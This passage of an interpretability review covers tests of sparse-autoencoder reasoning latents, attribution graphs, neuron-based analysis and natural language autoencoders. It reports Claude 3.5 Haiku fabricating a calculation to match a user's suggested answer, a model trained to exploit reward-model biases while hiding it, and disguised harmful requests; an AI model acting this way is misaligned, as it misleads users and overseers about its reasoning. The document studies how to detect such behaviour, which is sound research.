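| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Mathematics | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

Ma and colleagues report that inserted tokens triggered between 45% and 90% of candidate latents in the 14 main configurations, with an average of 74%. Of the other eight configurations, two on Gemma-2 models had rates of only 43%, and two that ranked latents by other measures had rates of 95% and 96%. These figures include small effects. The tokens had large effects on an average of 44% of candidates in the main configurations but on at most 8% in the Gemma-2 models, so sensitivity to single words varies a good deal between models.

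The experiment shows that a few words are often enough to activate these latents, which is a good reason not to use them as detectors of reasoning. The experiment is weaker evidence that the latents represent only words. "Wait" is a sign that someone is about to reconsider, so a model that reads it in the middle of a web page might briefly represent reconsideration.

### Searching for counterexamples

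The remaining latents hardly responded to inserted words, so Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, search for counterexamples. It saw texts on which a latent fired strongly and proposed what the latent detects. It then wrote two kinds of test:

- **False positives** are texts that fit the proposed pattern but contain no reasoning. They counted if the latent reached at least half its maximum strength on the original reasoning texts.
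- **False negatives** are paraphrases of reasoning on which the latent had fired. They counted if its strength stayed below 5% of that maximum.

The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early after three successes of each kind. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the latent. In the 14 main configurations, it classified none of the 248 latents tested as genuine reasoning latents, with high confidence in 236 cases. Another 126 tests in the other configurations also found none. Many latents responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

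These cut-offs are demanding, so each successful counterexample is a serious mismatch between the latent and its label. But a few counterexamples from a determined search do not show how often a latent fails on ordinary text. The protocol also lacks a positive control, such as running the same search on latents for less controversial concepts like baseball to see how many pass. If nearly all failed, the result would be weak evidence about reasoning in particular. It would also help to check that the paraphrases still contain the original reasoning, since the model generated them to make the latent fail.

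The null result also partly reflects how Ma and colleagues selected candidate latents. Text containing mathematical reasoning differs from general web text in subject, tone and vocabulary as well as in reasoning, and the Pile also contains scientific papers, which include plenty of reasoning. Ranking latents by this contrast will therefore find many that detect mathematics or a formal style. A stricter comparison would keep the subject fixed, for example by comparing a worked solution with a plain statement of the same facts. For their DeepSeek experiments, Ma and colleagues used the same SAE as Galichin and colleagues but selected candidates by effect size, so the result does not directly test the 46 latents that Galichin and colleagues chose.

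Finally, the tests measure how a model responds to text that someone else wrote, so they could miss a latent that is active when the model has to find a solution but not when it reads one.

### Steering the candidates

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top candidates on mathematics, again adding each direction at twice the latent's maximum strength:

| Steering | AIME | GPQA |
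|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Latent 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Latent 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Latent 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls these changes "minimal", while the main text calls them minimal changes or degradations. The main text's description is fairer, because latent 1053 cut GPQA accuracy by almost two thirds, to 13.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Steering strongly enough along any one of many directions can make a model incoherent, so this drop does not show that latent 1053 is a reasoning latent. Ma and colleagues rightly treat steering as a poor test of what a latent represents, and the same objection applies to the gains Galichin and colleagues found.

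### Latents for whole passages

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* argues that a single token may be the wrong place to look for a reasoning step, and trains its SAE on whole steps. *Beyond Token Scale*, published in September 2026, responds directly to Ma and colleagues with an SAE that encodes the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. The researchers trained this SAE and two token-level SAEs on the same text with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and searched each dictionary for one latent per reasoning relation, such as planning, induction or backtracking. They fixed the chosen latents and their thresholds before testing them on rewritten passages.

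Some of these passages kept the reasoning but lost the cue words, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". Others kept the cue words without the reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance". The passage-level latent for backtracking detected 66% of the passages that backtracked without cue words, while each token-level SAE detected less than 5%. One of the token-level SAEs did best on the original passages, as expected if it relied on the cues.

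This is good evidence that a single latent can respond to a change of plan without the usual words. Both kinds of SAE had the same width and average number of active latents, so sparsity alone does not force a dictionary to learn cue words. But the latent missed a third of the cases, and it was not tested with a search for counterexamples like the one Ma and colleagues ran. A passage about someone turning back on a blocked road is also about backtracking, but the model does not have to backtrack to process it. The latent may therefore represent a topic in the text rather than a step in the model's own reasoning.

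### Testing groups of latents

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents and accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many. A fair test of that possibility would define reasoning by what the model does. For backtracking, researchers could insert an error into a half-finished solution, let the model continue, and record whether it goes back to correct the error. They would then train probes to predict the correction from activations recorded before the model writes "wait" or anything similar. One probe would use a single latent, another a group of perhaps 16 or 64, and a third the full activation. Finally, they would test the probes on new subjects and on solutions with misleading cue words but no error.

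| Full activation | Group of latents | Single latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Predicts | Predicts | One latent tracks backtracking |
| Predicts | Predicts | Fails | The SAE spreads it over several latents |
| Predicts | Fails | Fails | The SAE loses it or spreads it over many more latents |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The layer does not represent it linearly, or at all |

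A probe on thousands of latents can use almost everything in the reconstruction. Its success would show that the SAE preserves the information, but not that it divides reasoning into parts a person can understand.

The last step would be to suppress the group while the model works. If the group carries out backtracking, the model should leave more errors uncorrected but still be able to write "wait" and solve problems that contain no error. Suppressing an equally active group of other latents should not have this effect. This result would show only that the group matters. Finding out how its latents work together requires tracing how they affect one another, which is the aim of attribution graphs.

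## Tracing multi-step reasoning through dictionary features

An SAE describes a model's state at one layer, but reasoning is a sequence of states, each computed from earlier ones. To trace that sequence, researchers need to know which latents cause which others to fire.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

Besides attention heads, a transformer layer usually contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token's activation separately. Suppose a "Dallas" latent is active in one SAE before an MLP, and a "Texas" latent is active in another SAE after it. To find out whether the first caused the second to activate, a researcher would have to follow the signal through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response depends on everything else in the activation.

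In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed using transcoders to avoid this problem. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its latents replace the MLP's neurons, and each latent reads from one fixed direction and writes to another.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can also write to later layers. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents' strengths $f^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

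$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

Cross-layer transcoders make circuits shorter, because models often strengthen the same feature over several layers and per-layer transcoders need a new latent each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" latents in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only latents in the first layer.

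### Rebuilding the model for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues replace all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions and call the result a replacement model. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, which had 10 million latents, the replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. The test used only words that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest ones.

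Small errors in early layers grow in later ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which corrects these errors:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They replace each MLP with the transcoder latents that are active on this prompt.
3. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.
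4. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each earlier token, at their recorded values. They do the same with the factors that normalise the activations.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model. The error terms guarantee this for any transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good.

Step 4 makes the direct effect of one latent on another linear. If latent $s$ has strength $a_s$ and its connection to latent $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, it contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to the input of $t$. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes. The nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible next words. For example, a "say Austin" latent might receive 3.0 from "Texas", 2.0 from "say a capital", 0.5 directly from "Dallas" and 1.5 from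 error terms. Its total input is then 7.0, and the 21% that comes from error terms is unexplained.

A graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the nodes and arrows that matter least to the answer. This pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by about 90% and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers manually group those with similar roles.

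### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

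The graph suggests that the model both works out the state and uses a shortcut that skips it. In one path, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents. In another, "capital" latents activate latents for saying the name of a capital. These two paths meet at latents for saying "Austin". The "Dallas" latents also connect directly to the "Austin" latents, without going through "Texas".

The researchers tested the graph by inhibiting groups of latents in the original model, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength, which is a stronger change than removing them. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital" directly, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

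The researchers then replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not respond this way. But the swap does not show how much of the original answer depended on "Texas", because it also adds a strong signal for California. The inhibition tests help here because they show that "Dallas" normally contributes to "Texas".

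The intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some changes in latents before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

### How much a graph leaves out

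Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from this quarter, and even in those cases the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is reconstruction error, which was 21.7% for the largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 11.5% for the one on the 18-layer model. An error term has no incoming arrows, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect with two scores. Completeness is the share of nodes' inputs that does not come from error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, completeness was almost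 the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

The second score is lower because the unexplained share compounds with each step along a path. If a fifth of every node's input came from error terms, a researcher could trace 64% of the influence back through two steps, but only 11% through ten. Errors also tend to be larger on unusual text. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so researchers could not tell from the graph why the model refused.

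Graphs also leave out inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can be important. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to notice that these latents are off. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

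Finally, the local replacement model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely its mechanisms match the original model's, and they test it by making the same change in both models. When they removed a latent from the original model, the effects on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. One layer after a change, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, so a graph is more reliable for a single step than for a long path.

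### When the transcoder takes a shortcut

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes one way these graphs can go wrong. In a toy model with a known circuit, a cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but did not show how the model produced it.

Suppose a model's first MLP turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and its second turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful transcoder has a "Dallas" latent that writes "Texas" in the first layer and a "Texas" latent that writes "Austin" in the second. But a cross-layer transcoder can use a single "Dallas" latent to write "Texas" in the first layer and "Austin" in the second. Both transcoders predict the MLP outputs perfectly.

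The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues charge each active latent

$$\lambda \tanh\left(c\,\lVert d_i \rVert f_i\right)$$

where $f_i$ is its strength and $d_i$ joins its decoder directions for all layers into one long vector. With $c = 1$, strengths of 1 and directions of length 1, the two faithful latents cost $2\tanh(1)\lambda = 1.52\lambda$. The single latent has a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$ and costs only $0.89\lambda$. As with absorbed and combined latents, the penalty rewards merging two things into one.

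Replacing "Texas" with "California" after the first MLP can reveal the difference, because the model then answers "Sacramento" while the shortcut transcoder still predicts "Austin". The direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph could therefore be a real shortcut in the model, an artefact of the transcoder, or some of both.

An ordinary transcoder cannot skip a layer in this way because its latents write only to their own MLP's output. The conference paper reports preliminary evidence that the two types of transcoder sometimes lead to very different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models. Comparing them is a useful check, although ordinary transcoders leave more of the influence unexplained and produce longer paths.

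### How absorption, combinations and binding affect a graph

Absorption can make an intermediate step disappear from the graph. If a "Houston" latent has absorbed "Texas", the general "Texas" latent does not fire on prompts about Houston. The graph then shows an arrow straight from "Houston" to "Austin", as if the model had memorised the answer, even though the "Houston" latent is adding the "Texas" direction. Comparing graphs for several Texan cities can reveal this. If "Texas" appears for most of them but not for Houston, the dictionary is a likely cause, and a linear probe can check whether the model still represents Texas.

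Ameisen and colleagues found a related problem with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No latent was active on all twelve, so there was no general latent for saying "during", and latents were more specific in larger transcoders. Grouping latents by hand can restore the general step on one prompt, but different latents may be active on the next, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is using the same mechanism.

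Combination latents can also make reasoning look like memorisation. If a dictionary has one latent for "capital of the state containing Dallas", the graph needs only one arrow to reach "Austin". However, some combinations are a real part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give a simple proof for addition. A latent's input, before its threshold, is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, plus a constant. Writing it as $h$, we have

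$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A latent that fires when its input is positive and that detects both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Such a latent therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the separate numbers, so the model needs intermediate units for particular pairs.

Researchers found latents for intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the approximate size of the answer while another combines the final digits, using latents for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Inhibiting those latents spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. The researchers had first labelled one such latent "sum ends in 5" after looking only at the texts on which it fired, but that label describes the result of the step rather than the step itself.

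When a graph lacks binding information, meaning it doesn't record which attribute belongs to which entity, the token positions of its nodes can help. A "tall" latent at the end of a sentence about Alice, for example, suggests that Alice is tall. Position is less helpful once the model has gathered information about several people at one token. The graph may then contain "Alice", "Bob" and "tall" without showing who is tall, unless the dictionary has separate latents for each role.

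Sometimes the model itself fails to combine concepts. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. Latents for "how to" requests and for bombs were active, but the model did not connect them and began to answer. Latents for "make a bomb" became active only after the model had written those words. When the researchers activated one of these latents earlier, the model could recognise the request as harmful and refuse, so the latent represented something that the separate "how to" and bomb latents did not.

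### Explaining attention

Fixing the attention patterns makes the arrows linear, but the graph then leaves out why a head reads from one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that an attention head selected this word because it followed the previous "Aunt".

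The omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a latent for text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. In further tests, "correct answer" latents affected the choice, apparently by directing attention. Binding tags may work similarly, so a graph could miss them even if the dictionary represented every concept correctly.

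An attention score depends on two vectors, a query from the token that is reading and a key from the token it may read from. To replace all of GPT-2's components with sparse dictionaries, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses separate transcoders for queries and keys, another kind for the information that heads move, and ordinary ones for the MLPs. Ignoring constant offsets, the predicted score for a head is

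$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (u_i \cdot v_j)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of query latent $i$ and key latent $j$, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions for that head. A large positive term means that the first latent makes the head look for tokens with the second. With 10 to 20 latents of each kind active per token, one score has 100 to 400 terms. This gives a reason for the choice of token, but adds many more connections to an already complicated graph.

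Neuronpedia, a website for examining dictionaries, can now produce graphs that include attention units for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The graphs use replacement models from the research group OpenMOSS and list the pairs of latents that contribute most to each attention choice.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which pairs of query-side and key-side latents explain a change in behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions in a set correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm. Harm latents on the key side interacted with refusal latents on the query side to reduce attention to the correct option. Steering negatively on a single refusal latent raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers present this as an early result, but it shows that dictionary latents can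 help explain attention when attention is the main part of the computation.

### From one prompt to the model's weights

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. A more general description would use the weights between latents, which are the same in every context. For latents connected directly through the residual stream, the weight $V_{st}$ is the inner product between what latent $s$ writes and what latent $t$ reads.

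Many of these weights are misleading. Latents share a limited number of dimensions, so two unrelated latents can have a large weight between them even if they never fire together. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) define interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that even a perfect dictionary would not remove these weights, because the features would still share the same limited dimensions.

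Ameisen and colleagues reduce the problem by taking into account how often latents fire together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

The adjusted weight between two latents is zero if they never fire together, however large their original weight. For a latent that promotes the names of games, the adjustment removed many unrelated connections and kept one to "ultimate frisbee". But it also hides the connection when one latent always prevents another from firing, because those two never fire together.

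A role found on one prompt may not apply elsewhere. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report that an attention head's behaviour on varied text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They found that the mechanism for selecting an answer to a multiple-choice question also operates on a much broader range of text.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use weights to describe individual SAE latents without running the model on any text. They compare a latent's encoder direction with the model's input vectors for words to see which words activate it, and its decoder direction with the output vectors to see which words it promotes. They use two further comparisons to measure how the latent affects the queries and keys of the next layer's attention heads.

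Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its top ten words have similar spellings, those words have similar vectors, and its effect is concentrated on a few words. On the output side, about 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met all three conditions. These shares depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers was fairly stable when they varied them. In Llama-3.1-8B, latents in early layers mostly detected input words, while more than half of those in the final layer promoted recognisable output words.

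In tests of the output predictions on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a semantic latent changed the score of the predicted word more than removing a similar non-semantic latent in 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the layer. Each test used the text on which the semantic latent fired most strongly, so the results do not show how consistent its effect is on other text. The method is also most informative near the model's input and output, because most latents in the middle layers have no clear connection to particular words. Their roles depend more on how other latents and attention heads use them. Latents that represent intermediate reasoning steps are probably in this group.

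### From short calculations to long chains of thought

The Dallas example shows that dictionary latents can reveal an intermediate step in answering a short factual question. Lindsey and colleagues also made graphs for individual steps in a written chain of thought, where they could compare the model's explanation with its computation.

In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to calculate the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64. In another, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It cannot calculate this cosine directly, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Inhibiting the latents for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" made it less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its calculation to match. In the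 square-root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change its final answer.

This is good evidence that a graph can expose a misleading explanation. However, the graph explains only one number in a short calculation, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. It also does not show why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

Long solutions are also hard to trace because they involve so many active latents. In the largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 latents were active per token. The reasoning model in Galichin and colleagues' work averaged 12,400 tokens per answer on AIME problems. At 235 latents per token, an answer of that length would contain about 2.9 million active latents, and removing nine-tenths of them would still leave 290,000. Each written token is also an output with its own graph, so explaining the final answer does not explain the rest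 of the solution.

Part of this tracing is easier when a model writes out its steps. If it writes "the state is Texas" before naming the capital, a researcher can examine each step separately without tracing everything back to the original question. But the model still has to select which earlier result to use and whether to rely on it. Much of this selection depends on attention, which standard graphs do not explain.

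Graphs could nevertheless help test candidate reasoning latents. If the arrows from a latent that fires just before "wait" lead only to latents for saying "wait", the latent probably helps choose that word. If they also lead to latents involved in the new calculation, the latent is a better candidate for a test that suppresses it while the model works. The test would have to let attention change, because the latent's only effect might be to make the model attend to an earlier line again.

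## Neurons and written descriptions as alternatives to dictionaries

In response to these failures, some researchers have gone back to the model's own neurons, and some train language models to describe activations in sentences. Others still use SAEs, but only to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's interpretability team, which trained the dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, long aimed to decompose models fully into readable parts. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted much of its effort to work that could help AI safety within about 18 months.

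### Back to neurons

In most recent language models, an MLP neuron reads the activation $x$ along two directions, $g$ and $u$, and writes along a third, $w$:

$$n = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = n\,w$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so $g$ works as a gate that is nearly closed when $g \cdot x$ is well below zero. When the gate is open, the sign of $u \cdot x$ determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts $w$. Researchers often study these two cases, called the neuron's poles, separately.

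Researchers became interested in dictionaries because some neurons seem to have several unrelated meanings, which they usually attribute to superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, disputes this, partly by re-examining evidence that Cammarata had helped to produce. In the image model InceptionV1, a car feature had seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons. If the network stored the car feature there, later neurons should read it back out, but Cammarata reports that none do.

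Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% of the new version's. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but did not mix unrelated ones.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2–4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as one function. Many apparently unrelated meanings turn out to have developed from one another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This account is plausible, but people can find links between many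 pairs of concepts after the fact. It would help to know how often they find links between contexts paired at random.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give Goodfire's more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used its output, and clustered the resulting circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

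Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Using the description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. When a neuron was removed, replacing its strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The 95% figure has the same weakness as automated description tests for SAE latents, because the comparison was with random text, which rarely includes passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the neuron. The 73% figure is better evidence because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires on each token.

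The finding about sparsity may not extend to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku used only a few hundred latents per token, although it only approximated the MLPs' output. A particular task may involve far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work at Transluce with showing that circuits of neurons can be sparse and faithful.

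### What a neuron adds to the model

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both the text that activates a neuron and the neuron's output, which they read with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. As Anthropic explains, the J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which reads out the concepts in a vector.

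One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about a password-cracking tool and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The automated description of when it fires does not mention the name.

A neuron's output always lies along the same line, so a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs adds the same vector, or its negative, each time. Either that vector is useful in all of these contexts, as "John" is, or it adds something irrelevant. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

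*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Much like SAE latents, neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Problems that move to groups of neurons

Neurons are part of the model, so a sparsity penalty cannot distort them. If a "dog" neuron does not fire on spaniels, that reflects the model rather than a dictionary error, though it could still mislead someone who monitors only that neuron. In Cammarata's larger image models, neurons for specific cars replace a general car neuron, much as general latents split in wider dictionaries. Detecting cars in general then takes a group of neurons.

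Neurons also have limits as units for explaining combinations and context. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A list of active neurons does not show which colour goes with which shape when an input contains several coloured shapes. Tigges and colleagues explain a neuron's role in a given context by the neurons around it. This directly addresses context dependence, but it makes the circuit, rather than the individual neuron, the unit of explanation.

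Even if neurons were readable, the residual stream would still contain superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons that all write to the same 4,096 dimensions, so their outputs have to overlap. Attention heads and later neurons read from this mixture.

It is also unclear how well the results hold on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that a model can learn only from its prompt, such as the word grids of Park and colleagues. Not every network has readable neurons, either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and readable explanations of AlexNet, an older image model, than neurons did. This fits Cammarata's view that architecture matters, since the neurons in the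 original InceptionV1 were also hard to read.

### Training a model to describe activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of latents with a paragraph of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation into a description. The other, the reconstructor $R$, turns the description back into an activation. Together they minimise

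$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(a)$$

where $a$ is the activation and $z$ the description. Plain copies of the model produce nonsense at first, so the researchers begin by training both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. Each later training step works as follows:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word's input vector would normally go, and writes several descriptions.
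2. The reconstructor predicts an activation from each description.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that gave the smallest errors.
4. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the same errors.

An extra penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial writing style. Explained variance rises from 0.3–0.4 after the summaries to 0.6–0.8.

Written descriptions can express some of the structure that dictionaries handle badly. The phrase "a red square beside a blue circle" preserves the binding between colours and shapes, which a list of latents can lose. A description that mentions a spaniel does not have to mention a dog, because the reader knows spaniels are dogs. The verbaliser may also be able to use information that the model stores nonlinearly, which SAEs and linear probes can miss.

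Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find the common cause of such habits. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of a reward-model bias.

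The comparison somewhat favored the NLA. The researchers trained both tools on generic text, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained what that model had learned about the biases. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides other evidence that descriptions can reveal more than the model's answers do. When asked for a writer's native language or the period of a book, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This was true for almost every wording of the question.

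### Fluent descriptions that are false

The training rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a description that mentions words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to reconstruct the activation, a researcher could delete the claim about the model's decision, or replace it with a false one that has a similar effect on the reconstruction, and the score would stay about the same.

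Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested several versions of this worry. They first checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. They then checked the descriptions' claims about the input against the actual text. False claims were common and did not become rarer with training, although most had some connection to the subject. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred at several tokens. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

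They also tested whether descriptions capture something that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", then reconstructed activations from both versions. When they added the difference to the model's activation, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The second test is more convincing because the edit did not contain the new answer. Šekrst and Geld object that even this test shows only that the state affects the choice, not that the state is a belief about rewards.

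*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced single claims in the descriptions of a public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B with false alternatives. The reconstruction got clearly worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is present. Probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject, so many of the details were probably not in the activation. In small artificial settings, Dingeto did find private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor depended on. A separately trained reconstructor was mostly unaffected by this wording.

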